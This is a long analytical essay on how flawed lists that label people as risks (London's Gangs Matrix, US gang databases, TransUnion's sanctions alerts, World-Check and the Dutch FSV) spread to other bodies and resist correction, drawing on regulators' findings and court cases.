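The Met had set no limit on how long it kept the data. In some boroughs, when officers removed a person from the Matrix, they kept that person's details on an informal list of "gang associates" on an officer's personal system drive. Police therefore continued to monitor people whom their own intelligence no longer linked to a gang.

Incentives help explain why officers keep unofficial copies. Officials told Amnesty International of a general pressure from police gang units to "keep people on" in case they later committed a violent offence (*Met Police using racially discriminatory Gangs Matrix database*). An officer who removes a name may have to answer for it if that person later stabs someone, but is unlikely to be asked about a name left on too long. A private list lets the officer follow the removal rule and still have the name on record if the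 person later offends.

The Met also shared the official list, in full and unredacted, with a range of public and private bodies, some of which had no statutory role in preventing crime. Officers sent it unencrypted by various unsecured routes. Recipients included councils, housing providers, schools, the benefits department, the driver licensing agency and the Home Office, which handles immigration. Some agencies set up their own databases, according to Ffrench and Whitfield.

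A recipient could do things that a police intelligence officer could not, such as issue an eviction notice. A former housing officer and a worker in a borough gangs unit told Amnesty that these notices were a routine way to put pressure on a listed person, which also threatened the rest of the household. Ffrench and Whitfield repeat two more cases from Amnesty's research. In one, a young man lost his college place after the college learned that the police had listed him. In the other, a family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son gave up gang life, although he had been dead for more than a year. These are individual accounts collected by a campaign group, so they show the kind of harm that copies can do but not how common it was.

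The Met had good reasons to share some of the information. Councils and charities can offer mentors, training or a new home away from a rival gang, and prisons need to know which inmates to keep apart. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, accepted this in the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix* (2018), but she objected to how much the Met shared and with whom. A youth worker helping one teenager, for example, does not need a spreadsheet of everyone in the borough whom police suspect.

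### The Newham email

On 26 January 2017 an employee of Newham Council, in east London, emailed 44 recipients both the redacted and unredacted versions of the Matrix, which the police had sent to the council earlier. The recipients included the council's youth offending team, outside organisations and a voluntary agency. According to the ICO, the files covered 203 people and gave their dates of birth, home addresses and alleged gangs, and whether they were prolific firearms offenders or knife carriers.

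Between May and September 2017, rival gang members obtained photographs of the unredacted version through Snapchat. The police had compiled the list to protect people from gang violence, and it included addresses. The regulator learned that the gang members had used Snapchat because two of them separately told their probation officer, Professional Security reported.

Newham suffered several serious gang attacks that year, and the victims included people named in the leaked file. One was a 14-year-old boy, known as Chris in the official review of his death, who died in September 2017. The regulator said that it was not possible to say whether the leak had caused any individual incident, which leaves the question open, but Newham Council stated that the Commissioner's report had found "no causal connection". Neither the regulator nor the police could establish how the file got from the 44 inboxes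 to Snapchat, so nobody can trace a killing to the email or rule out a link.

The council did not report the breach to the ICO, and began its own investigation only in December 2017. It says it was worried about interfering with a police inquiry. The ICO fined it £145,000 in April 2019, under the older law that applied at the time of the leak, and found that the council had no specific agreement, policy or guidance for handling the Matrix. The council replied that it did have information-sharing protocols, though "clearly they could have been better". The money went to the Treasury, as such fines do, not to the 203 people. Neither the ICO's announcement nor the council's statement describes any attempt to get the file back from the 44 recipients, and by then nobody could have recalled the photographs.

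The fine also shows that the regulator could pursue a recipient of the list in its own right, because under UK data protection law a council is responsible for the personal data it holds, whoever compiled it. The US auditors who examined the terrorist watchlist looked only at the agencies that ran it.

### What the regulator ordered

The ICO opened its investigation in October 2017, after Amnesty raised concerns. In November 2018 it concluded that the Matrix had a valid purpose but that the Met had breached five data protection principles. The Met asked for a preliminary notice with six months to respond. The ICO judged the breaches too serious for that, issued a full enforcement notice and gave the Met six months to comply. It did not order the Met to stop keeping the list.

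The main orders appear below beside the changes that MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) and later documents reported.

| What the Met had to do | What it later reported |
|---|---|
| Explain what makes someone a gang member and what intelligence shows it; write guidance on using social media | A new operating procedure, and training for officers in each area |
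| Mark victims clearly apart from suspects | Separate victim and offender grades in the data for councils |
| Erase informal lists of people who no longer qualified | No published account of a search for them |
| Review all sharing with other bodies, and make sure that recipients could interpret the data | Sharing of lists stopped, then resumed under signed agreements |
| Assess the effect on people's privacy | An assessment, published on the Met's website |
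| Encrypt the data | A move to a secure storage system that logs each user |

The ICO ordered the Met to destroy informal copies of the list that the force had never authorised, which was unusual because regulators normally deal with the official record. Its order on sharing was weaker. As the ICO described it, the Met had to decide whether sharing was necessary and justified, and make sure recipients understood what they were reading. This covered future transfers but would not have removed a spreadsheet that a housing association had saved in 2015.

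### 374 names, then 1,100 more

In February 2020 the ICO accepted that the Met had complied with the enforcement notice and discharged it. According to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*, 374 people had come off the Matrix since the previous autumn. MOPAC reports that the Met removed 488 people from the green band in a review that ended in summer 2019. The two counts probably cover different periods or groups.

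The green-band review also showed that some of the files had contained little evidence. Officers found new evidence of gang membership for many of the people they kept on the list, so that an auditor could check every remaining green entry. Those people had been listed as gang members, and exposed to the consequences, before anyone had put together an auditable case. Searching for evidence to support an existing label is also a poor way to test whether the label is right.

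MOPAC reviewed the Matrix again in October 2022 and found that black Londoners were still over-represented. The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022) then announced the removal of more than 1,100 people from the green band, 65% of everyone on the list. On those figures, the Matrix shrank from about 1,700 names to about 600. The force could therefore do without most of a list that the regulator, the ICO, had accepted less than three years earlier. The ICO had judged how the Met handled the data but had not tried to decide who belonged on the list. The removals do not prove that the 1,100 entries were false, since the Met chose the lowest-risk group and wanted to reduce racial disparity.

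By then the Met was days away from a court hearing. Awate Suleiman, a musician, and UNJUST had brought a claim with the help of Liberty, a human rights organisation. Suleiman had suspected for years that he was on the Matrix, because police repeatedly arrested him for offences he had not committed. People had no ordinary way to find out whether they were on the list. Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) recounts that he asked the Met for over 30 months without getting an answer, and learned that he was not on it only when he began legal proceedings.

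The parties settled in November 2022. The Met conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Met had operated it without clear, published and legally enforceable policies until 31 October 2022, and could not show that its interference with people's lives was proportionate. The Met did not admit racial discrimination.

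The terms required the Met to tell all third parties and partner agencies which people it had removed from the Matrix. It also had to tell anyone who asked whether their name had been on the list, unless a specific legal exemption applied. If it refused, it had to give its reasons to the ICO, which could review the case. People still on the list could ask what the Met had shared about them and what action had followed. Before this, the Met had answered such requests by neither confirming nor denying.

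The notices the Met had to send were the closest the affair came to a recall. Ffrench and Whitfield's account of the settlement terms includes no duty on recipients to delete anything or confirm that they had, whereas the US judge who ordered a clean-up in Ibrahim's case required sworn declarations for each list. In London, what happened next depended on the council or landlord that received each notice. The settlement also relied on the people affected to come forward, and Liberty warned that hundreds might never learn that the police had held data on them.

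The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024. It first proposed deleting the data within three months. UNJUST and Liberty objected that people would lose their chance to find out whether they had been on it. The force then agreed to keep the data for a year, solely to answer requests, before destroying it on 13 February 2025.

A person wrongly listed would normally want the original Matrix deleted, but deletion also removes the best evidence for tracing the copies. If the Met has destroyed the Matrix on schedule, a woman who finds the word "gang" in her son's council file in 2026 cannot ask the Met to check it against the Matrix, and the council's note has no issuer to correct it. The Met could have deleted the scores and intelligence while a separate body kept a bare record of who had been on the list, who had received the list and when. That record would also be sensitive, so access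 to it should be restricted and it should be kept only for a limited time.

The Met replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harm Assessment, an existing tool that it adapted. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals*, the scoring draws on the Cambridge Harm Index and the Office for National Statistics, both of which weigh crimes by seriousness. Ffrench and Whitfield acknowledge that the tool is more systematic, scores offences and limits how long people stay on it, and that the Met does not share its contents with partner agencies. They also note that 67% of the people on it in May 2024 were black, and that the Met could not explain why. Keeping the list inside the force limits copying better than any of the earlier rules did, although officers can still discuss individuals with partners when trying to help those individuals.

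### How could anyone tell that the informal lists were gone?

The ICO said that it was satisfied "after reviewing the evidence provided by the MPS", the organisation it was investigating. The ICO had found that for several years the Met had no effective central oversight or audit of the Matrix. Headquarters had to rely on the borough officers who had kept the lists to say what was on their own drives.

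In 2021, MOPAC described strict controls on new copies of the Matrix. The Met had moved it to a storage system called Box, which recorded who viewed, downloaded or edited it. Auditors checked the logs each month and could ask an officer to justify opening a particular record. An inspection team visited local units and interviewed staff, and users who had not looked at the Matrix for six months lost access. These controls would not find a spreadsheet that an officer had saved before the move to Box, and MOPAC's update describes no search of officers' drives.

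The Met could have partly checked for remaining copies by searching its network drives, shared folders and mailboxes for files containing several names of people it had removed from the list, then publishing the number of lists it found. The search would have missed copies in notebooks or on memory sticks and personal phones. It would also have required someone to keep the removed names until the search was done, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to erase them. Even so, a report that searchers had found and deleted, say, eleven lists would have been more convincing than an assurance that none remained.

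The Met drew up a standard agreement for sharing the Matrix with councils, and by January 2021 twelve boroughs had signed it. Barnet Council's *Data Sharing Agreement* allows named staff to see the Matrix only as an on-screen preview, with no downloads or paper copies. They must consult the Met before passing information on and record who they pass it to. Anyone who learns that an entry is inaccurate must tell the parties they shared it with.

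But people can copy what they see on a screen. Barnet Council's *The Gang Violence Matrix (GVM)*, the risk assessment that goes with the agreement, acknowledges that if staff record a person's status in the council's own files, the council's retention periods apply. A housing officer who reads the preview and types "gang member, amber" into a tenancy file has lawfully made a new copy. If the Met removes the person a month later, the name disappears from the preview but the note remains. The officer would learn of the removal only by checking the preview again. The assessment rated the risk of keeping data too long as low, and assigned the risk of inaccurate data to the police.

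In 2018 MOPAC asked for a system in which people could leave the Matrix and the gang label would not "follow" them. The Met reported in response that its training told officers to check a person's current status before acting. This is probably the most useful of the reforms, because it works even when nobody knows where the old copies are. But it requires whoever holds an old note to have access to the current list, and most of the bodies that received the Matrix before 2018 had no such access for at least a year after the Met stopped sharing it.

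In 2018 the ICO said it would separately investigate how councils and other public bodies used police information about gangs, and its wider inquiry was still under way in April 2019. Such an inquiry, if it examined those bodies' own files, could have answered the question the enforcement notice left open.

### Gang files in the United States

American police forces keep similar lists, but the United States has no general data protection authority that can order a police department to erase one or fine a recipient for leaking it. A federal rule requires criminal intelligence systems funded by certain federal grants to review their entries, destroy unreliable ones and tell recipient agencies about corrections, but the main penalty for breaking it is losing the grant. California has gone furthest of the states. Its attorney general oversees the statewide gang database, CalGang, and in 2020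 cut off access to the records that Los Angeles police had entered, after prosecutors charged officers with falsifying some of them.

Chicago had no such overseer when the city's Office of Inspector General reviewed its police department's gang records in April 2019. The police had marked more than 134,000 people as gang members on arrest records. Over about a decade, more than 500 outside agencies had searched that information over a million times, including about 32,000 searches by immigration agencies. The department could not account for all the gang information it held. It did not notify the people it listed or give them a way to appeal.

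The inspector general could count the searches because outsiders queried a live system that logged them. As with the private organisations that search the US watchlist, the log does not cover any notes they made afterwards. The inspector general had weaker powers than the ICO. The office could recommend changes and publish its findings, and its follow-up review in 2021 found that the police had made little progress. The database ended only in September 2023, when a new civilian oversight commission voted to abolish it, a decision that bound the Chicago police but none of the 500 agencies.

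A gang label from Maryland had graver consequences. In March 2019 police in Prince George's County stopped Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran, outside a Home Depot where he was looking for work. An officer filled in a "gang field interview sheet" that listed him as a member of MS-13, a violent gang with roots in El Salvador. The listing was based on his Chicago Bulls hat and a hoodie with a design of banknotes, and on a confidential informant's statement that he belonged to a particular MS-13 clique. The police did not charge him with a crime, but they handed him to the immigration authorities.

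At a bond hearing the next month, the immigration judge was reluctant to give weight to the clothes but accepted the informant's word and kept Abrego Garcia in detention. An appeal board upheld the decision. According to Abrego Garcia's later complaint, his lawyer tried to question the officer who had written the sheet and learned that the department had suspended the officer. The officer's colleagues would not discuss the case. In October 2019 a different immigration judge barred the government from deporting Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, because a rival gang there had threatened him, and he went home to his family.

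On 15 March 2025 the government deported him to El Salvador anyway, where the authorities put him in a maximum-security prison. An immigration official told the court that the removal was an administrative error, made in good faith because of an existing removal order and his "purported membership in MS-13". The six-year-old label was therefore part of the government's explanation for the removal, although the government broke the law by ignoring the 2019 order. Judge Paula Xinis, who ordered the government to bring him back, was scathing about the evidence, pointing out that the informant had placed him in a New York clique when he had never lived in New York. The Supreme Court left in place the requirement that the government facilitate his return. He came back in June 2025 to face charges of transporting migrants, which he denied.

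Six years after the tip, officials defended the label by saying that two courts had found him to be a gang member. Both findings came from the bond proceedings, where he had the burden of showing that he was not a danger, and both depended on one informant's uncorroborated statement to the county police. The appeal had reviewed the same material. Whether he ever belonged to MS-13 remained in dispute. He denied it in 2019 and again in 2025, while the administration continued to assert it. Even if Prince George's County had destroyed its interview sheet, the bond decision would have remained in the federal files, which the county had no power to change.

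## Terrorist alerts on credit reports and World-Check

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of sanctioned people, including terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom it is generally illegal to do business. Anyone can read this list, whereas a car dealer cannot search the FBI's terrorist watchlist. Screening companies compare customers' names with such lists and sell the results. In the United States, the results may appear on a credit report, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to see their file, dispute an entry and have a correction sent to some of the businesses that received the error. People on the FBI's watchlist lack these rights. Banks also buy World-Check, a database of profiles of people and organisations that its compilers consider risky.

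### A match on two names

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, began selling sanctions alerts as an extra on its credit reports in September 2002. When a subscribing business asked for a customer's report, TransUnion sent only the customer's name to an outside firm called Accuity, which compared it with the Treasury's list. If the names were the same or similar, TransUnion printed an alert on the first page of the report, above the credit score. It held birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers but did not check them against the list.

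The company used names because a name was the only item that every entry on the Treasury's list had, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010). Some entries had no birth date or address. This was a good reason not to require a matching birth date, but it did not justify ignoring birth dates when both records had one.

The penalties for dealing with a listed person made the alerts easy to sell. Depending on the law, a wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $10 million and decades in prison, whereas a dealer who turned away an innocent customer lost one sale. In its sales presentation, TransUnion told lenders that the Treasury required them to comply and promised matching that would reduce false positives.

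TransUnion's contract barred subscribers from refusing anyone solely because of an alert. The Treasury advised that an alert was only a reminder to compare the customer's details with the list, and that a lender should disregard it if the details didn't match. Neither caveat appeared on the credit report, so a salesman who had not read the contract or the Treasury's website saw only the alert.

### Sandra Cortez's four disputes

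In March 2005, Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944, went to buy a car from a Subaru dealership in Colorado. She had a very good credit score, about 760, and had downloaded her TransUnion report beforehand. That report contained no alert, because TransUnion left the alerts off the reports it gave to consumers. The dealer's version had eight entries with the text "input name matches name on the OFAC database". They referred to Sandra Cortes Quintero, who was born in 1971.

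The finance manager had never seen such an alert. He looked at the Treasury's list, asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. Meanwhile, the dealership had her car keys and her down payment. By her count, she spent six and a half hours there. That evening the staff decided she was "probably" not the person on the list, and she got the car.

Cortez disputed the alerts four times, once by telephone and three times in writing. When she called, TransUnion's staff told her that her report had no alerts, so she faxed them the dealer's copy. The company replied with a form letter saying that it could not work out what she wanted and would treat her request as frivolous unless she supplied an account name and number. A sanctions alert has no account number. After her last letter, TransUnion wrote that the disputed information did not currently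 appear on her report. In June 2005 she asked the dealer to check, and the new report still had four entries. More than a year after her first complaint, a landlord's copy also had four. She had warned him about them before he read it, and he rented her the apartment.

TransUnion had a policy of never reinvestigating disputes about these alerts, because its legal staff had decided that the Fair Credit Reporting Act did not cover them. In court it argued that checking would have been pointless, since it could not change the Treasury's list. The judges called this argument disingenuous, because Cortez had asked TransUnion to stop linking her to the list, which it could do. The judges also rejected the argument that the alerts were outside her file because Accuity stored the data.

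TransUnion also argued that "match" meant only "possible match". The court responded by citing an earlier case about a report that a woman had been "involved" in a credit card scam, which was true, but she had been one of the victims. A credit bureau must aim for the greatest accuracy possible, and a literally true statement can fall short of that.

The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her distress and $750,000 to punish the company. The trial judge offered her a choice between $100,000 in punitive damages and a new trial on the amount. She accepted the $100,000 under protest, and the appeals court held that she could not then challenge the reduction, although it had concerns about the judge's reasoning.

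After Sandra Cortez sued, TransUnion blocked the alert for anyone with her name. This protected people with one name out of thousands, and it would have hidden a true match if a sanctioned person had used that name. Comparing birth dates would have been a better way to prevent false alerts and catch true matches.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

The Act covers consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports used in decisions about someone's credit, insurance, job or housing. Whether it also covers AI-generated hiring scores is disputed. Cortez's case shows where each duty applies.

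| Stage | The agency's duty | What TransUnion did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a report | Follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" | Compared names only |
| Access | Disclose everything in the file on request | Sent her reports without the alerts |
| Dispute | Reinvestigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct what is wrong or unverifiable | Did not reinvestigate |
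| After a deletion | Keep procedures to stop the entry reappearing | Told her the alerts were not on her report, then sent them out again |
| Unresolved dispute | Mark the entry as disputed in later reports | Added no note |

The Act also covers copies of a report that have already gone out. Once an agency has deleted an entry, the consumer can require it to notify any business they name that received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the recipient was an employer. The agency does not have to send these notices unless the consumer asks, and the Act does not make a recipient reopen a decision because of one.

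Consumers can name the recipients only if they know who they are, so the Act also requires an agency to disclose, on request, which companies obtained a report in the previous year. In effect, credit bureaus must keep a log of recipients and show it to the person concerned. Neither the Screening Center nor the Metropolitan Police, while it used the Matrix, routinely offered anything similar. An applicant must still act quickly, because the time limit for telling a lender may run out before a long dispute is over.

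A lender or landlord who refuses someone because of a report only has to send a notice afterwards, naming the agency that supplied it. An employer must also give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before refusing them a job. This gives the applicant a chance to challenge a false match while the job is still open, whereas a car buyer may find out only after losing the sale.

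Disputes about ordinary credit entries often succeed. In December 2012, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, reported to Congress on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter found potentially material errors, and roughly four in five of those who filed disputes had their reports changed in some way. In the agency's January 2015 follow-up, about 70% of people with unresolved disputes still thought that at least some of the information was wrong. These figures are old, and people without expert help may do worse.

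An error can also return after a successful dispute. The Cortez judges cited the case of a man named Philbin, whose TransUnion report included his father's tax lien. The company corrected the report and added a note telling readers not to confuse the two men. Two and a half years later, lenders refused him credit, and he found the lien on his report again. Lawsuits like his don't measure how often errors return, because people whose corrections last have no reason to sue.

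### Sergio Ramirez and the letter in the drawer

TransUnion changed little after the Cortez verdict. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), it still did not compare birth dates, middle initials or citizenship. It did begin requiring first and last names to match exactly, so "Cortez" would no longer match "Cortes", and describing people as a "potential match".

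On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife chose a Nissan at a dealership in Dublin, California, and agreed on a price. The dealer then ran a credit check, which produced an alert. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought it in her own name. The Colorado dealer had received much the same alert but treated its customer differently, at least looking up the Treasury's list before deciding.

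Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The first envelope contained the file and a summary of his rights but did not mention the alert. A second letter told him that his name was a potential match, without explaining how to dispute it. He cancelled a trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

He sued in 2012 on behalf of everyone who had received a letter like his second one between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. Both sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to potential creditors in those seven months. The jury found that the company had wilfully broken the Act and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages, which the Act allows without proof of loss, plus $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced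 to about $40 million by cutting the punitive damages.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, so the majority held that a plaintiff seeking damages must have suffered a concrete harm, one that closely resembles a harm American courts have traditionally recognised. Congress can create a right and set a sum for violating it, but a plaintiff cannot claim that sum in federal court without such a harm.

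The traditional wrong closest to false labeling is defamation, which requires that the statement reach someone other than the victim. The 1,853 people met that requirement. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought that calling someone a potential terrorist was close enough to calling them a terrorist.

The other 6,332 people had the same alert in their files, but the parties had not agreed that any creditor received it. Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone insulted in a letter left in the writer's desk drawer. Their lawyers argued that the alerts could have gone out at any time. Kavanaugh replied that a risk of future harm may justify an order to prevent it, but not damages for harm that has not happened. He gave the example of a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver swerves behind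 her, and who cannot sue him for damages.

The plaintiffs also pointed out that their claims covered 46 months, while the agreed figure covered only seven. People usually ask for their credit file when they are about to borrow, so reports on many of the 6,332 had probably gone to lenders during the other 39 months. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but said that the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted these people and proved it at trial.

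Thomas, joined by the three liberal justices, answered that companies owe the Act's duties to each consumer individually. For most of American history, he wrote, a person whose private right had been violated could sue without showing any further loss. He also thought the majority had underestimated the risk, since creditors had received alerts on almost a quarter of the class in only seven months. Justice Elena Kagan questioned why it was speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell these consumers' reports.

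Kagan's question shows why the desk-drawer comparison is weak. A person who hides an angry letter has probably decided not to send it, whereas a credit bureau keeps a file to sell reports from it. But the majority had a point about the evidence, because the class's lawyers had agreed to a figure that covered seven months and called no other class member to testify.

TransUnion agreed to pay $9 million to settle the case, according to *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). Anyone in the group of 6,332 could join the settlement by showing that a third party had received their alert during the class period. Of the 305 who applied, 147 succeeded, so at least 2% of the group had an alert sent to a third party. The true share may be higher, because claimants had to show what a dealer or lender had received 11 years earlier. In all, 1,939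 people were to receive more than $2,200 each, compared with about $7,300 under the jury's verdict.

The ruling ties liability for damages in federal court to sending out a false alert rather than to creating it. A company can therefore avoid paying damages if the person finds the alert before any business receives it, or cannot prove that a business did. Thomas noted that state courts might still hear such claims because the constitutional limit does not bind them.

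At least one appeals court has since required more proof. The *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Fourth Circuit ruled on a rental applicant's case, Fernandez v. RentGrow, and held that a plaintiff must show that a third party read and understood the misleading information, whether or not it led to a refusal. The landlord or leasing agent is best placed to know that, but may not remember and has little reason to help. The plaintiffs in the FBI watchlist case about private organisations faced a similar difficulty, because whoever had used the information held the evidence of harm.

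### Hundreds of thousands of alerts

CoreLogic Credco, like TransUnion, sold such alerts. When Marco Fernandez applied for a mortgage in October 2019, his lender bought a report from CoreLogic Credco. He alleged that the report listed him as a match for a suspected drug trafficker, Mario Alberto Fernandez Santana, who lived in Mexico and had a different date of birth and address.

In *Fernandez v. CoreLogic Credco, LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California approved a $58.5 million settlement. Over ten years, Credco had sent reports on about 705,000 people that contained at least one hit, match, possible match or "record for review". That figure does not measure how many of the alerts were false, but the company agreed to maintain procedures meant to stop its main product from reporting a "possible match" when only the name matched.

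The method of payment affected how many people were likely to receive money from the settlement. In the first version, people had to fill in a form to be paid, and the administrator based its price on 7% to 10% of them doing so. After the judge raised concerns, the parties agreed to post cheques to everyone they could identify from Credco's data, the same records the company had used to send out the alerts.

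Each of the 705,000 people would get about $48 if the administrator paid everyone and deducted all the approved costs. Another 3,600 who had asked for their files after Credco sent out an alert would get $1,000 each. The settlement would also give $500 each to 7,400 who had asked for their files but, the suit claimed, had not learned who received their reports. Credco promised to change its future reports, but the settlement did not require it to write to the lenders that had received the old ones, even though it had enough data to pay the people named in them.

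Another class of hundreds of thousands of car buyers, who also complained of false matches with the Treasury's list, settled with National Credit Center for $30 million in 2024, according to *Rodriguez v. National Credit Center, LLC*, a summary by their law firm, Berger Montague. The National Law Review reported on a new suit in August 2020 alleging that TransUnion was still comparing only first and last names. If that was true, the company had kept the method through two trials and 15 years of litigation.

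These cases suggest that damages are slow to change how a company matches people to watchlists. In 2010, losing to one consumer cost TransUnion $150,000 plus legal fees, a small sum for a company that the Cortez judges described as worth close to a billion dollars. Class actions raised the cost but took years. By the time Ramirez's class received its money, the alerts were 11 years old and the Act's deadlines for notifying the lenders had long passed.

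### World-Check and Finsbury Park Mosque

World-Check is a subscription database that banks use to assess the risk of doing business with someone. Regulators and police forces also subscribe. TransUnion's alerts pointed to a government list, so a lender could check the details against it. World-Check's staff write their own profiles from published material and put the subject in a category, such as "Terrorism", whether or not a government has accused the subject of anything.

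HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in north London in 2014, and several other banks refused to take the mosque as a customer. The mosque learned that World-Check had a profile of it only when the BBC told it on 20 June 2015, according to Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over "terrorism" allegation* (2017). Only subscribers could see the profile, and HSBC had evidently not mentioned it.

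The extremist preacher Abu Hamza led the mosque until 2003, and moderates later took it over (Brett Wilson Media Law Blog, 2017). The charity that now runs it is a company formed in 2010. World-Check's profile placed this company in the terrorism category based on press reports and allegations from years before the company existed. Those reports may have been accurate about the mosque's former leaders, but World-Check wrongly applied them to a new organisation with the same name and building, a kind of false match.

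Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, told iMediaEthics that the service collects "financial crime data from the public domain". This is useful to banks, which have to look out for money laundering and the financing of terrorism and cannot read the world's newspapers for every customer. But a compiler who files an old article under "Terrorism" makes an assessment that the newspaper did not make. TransUnion had used a similar defence when it said that it merely passed on information from the Treasury. That defence failed because TransUnion itself had connected the information to Cortez.

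The mosque sued for libel in March 2016. Thomson Reuters made a "qualified offer of amends", in which a publisher under English law accepts that its words carried a particular false meaning and offers to put matters right. It admitted publishing the false allegation that there were grounds to suspect the mosque of continuing links to terrorism, but said it had not meant to suggest this. It withdrew the allegation, expressed regret and paid the mosque's legal costs. It also paid damages, which The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017) reports as £10,000.

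In its statement to the court, the mosque said it "infers" that the profile caused the closure and the refusals. Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* reported the link with HSBC as fact. The timing and the number of refusals make the link likely, but the settlement did not require any bank to explain its decision. Banks had several ways of learning about the mosque's notorious past, and one could have refused it without reading the profile.

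The terms announced in court also covered only the database. Thomson Reuters removed the allegations from World-Check but did not promise to tell the banks that had already read the profile, and HSBC was not a party to the case. A bank that had written "terrorism risk" in its own file was not instructed to delete it. The mosque could show banks a public apology, much as people wrongly listed as dead can carry a letter from Social Security.

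### One claimant at a time

Middle East Eye also reported that HSBC and other banks had closed the accounts of several Muslim individuals, organisations and charities at around the same time. The mosque's lawyers told IBTimes UK (2017) that 25 to 30 people had contacted the firm because they believed they were in the database. They could not confirm this, because a customer whose account is closed without explanation cannot look up the profile. The head of the firm thought hundreds of claims might follow.

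Several features of English libel law keep such cases separate. Each claimant has to find the profile, obtain its wording and show that it defames them personally. They normally have one year from publication to sue, although a court can allow longer. The mosque sued nine months after the BBC's call. Someone who learned of a profile five years after losing an account would be in a much weaker position. A settlement with one claimant does not oblige the publisher to examine similar profiles, even if they also resulted from its habit of relying on old press reports.

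In the American class actions, a single faulty rule, comparing names alone, had affected everyone in the same way, so lawyers could define the class by that rule and find its members in the company's data. World-Check's profiles depend on separate decisions about separate sources, so a court would have to look at each one. Systematic errors are therefore easier to correct in bulk than a compiler's individual misjudgments, even though both reach the same banks.

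The London Stock Exchange Group has owned World-Check since it bought the data company Refinitiv in 2021. A person in the UK who suspects they are listed can use data protection law to ask the group for a copy of their data and to have errors corrected, subject to some exemptions. The group must then tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must name the recipients if the person asks. On paper this goes further than the American Act, because the person does not have to identify the recipients first and no six-month limit applies.

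These rights would not have helped the mosque, because data protection law covers living people, not companies. How much they help an individual depends on how the publisher interprets "disproportionate effort" when thousands of banks subscribe, and on whether it records who opened each profile. A bank that receives a correction must keep its own data on the person accurate, as Newham Council had to with the gang list, but it has no general duty to take the customer back.

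## The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

From November 2013 to February 2020 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, kept a database of possible fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), roughly "fraud signalling facility". It listed about 244,000 private citizens and 30,000 self-employed people without telling them. Since May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has normally required an organisation that corrects or erases a record to tell everyone who received it, but the tax authority had no list of who had received FSV records.

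### A tip, a tax deduction or a query

Local tax offices once kept fraud reports on paper and later in Excel. In 2009 the authority opened one office's logbook to other offices, and it later rebuilt the logbook as the FSV. The junior finance minister described its contents in *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a set of written answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Staff recorded anonymous tips, and taxpayers who claimed high travel costs while living close to work. They logged questions about people's income from municipalities and the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, so that somebody would answer them on time. They could also log a person as a possible victim of identity fraud. The minister conceded that the system's name was unfortunate.

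In a letter of January 2023, junior minister Marnix van Rij mentioned people whom staff had entered because of their deductions for gifts or medical costs (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2023). Some suspicions had an ethnic basis. The Dutch data protection regulator's decision to fine the tax authority, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022), cites internal instructions that singled out Turkish, Moroccan and Eastern European nationality for further checks. Officials also treated gifts to mosques, and large claims for medicine by people whose surnames ended in "-ić", as signs of fraud. The FSV had no field for nationality, but the accountants KPMG found the listed person's nationality in the free text of 313 out of 263,087 reports.

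The regulator wrote that when an inspector looked into a report and found no fraud, staff often did not note this in the FSV, and the suspicion remained. This was probably because the FSV served mainly to track incoming work, so an inspector who had settled a tax return had no need to open it again. The system also had no archive and no routine for clearing out old entries. In January 2019 an internal draft privacy assessment warned that the FSV did not clearly separate requests for information from fraud reports, which could create a "blacklist effect".

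### Who could see it

More than 5,000 employees had access to the list. In May 2019 the tax authority concluded that about 3,700 of them did not need it. Ministers later told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2020), that the tax authority had cut the number of authorisations to 1,229. According to the investigation report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, however, the tax authority had only added a letter to the internal link and trusted staff who received the new link not to share it. It never withdrew the old permissions, so anyone who learned or guessed the link could still get in.

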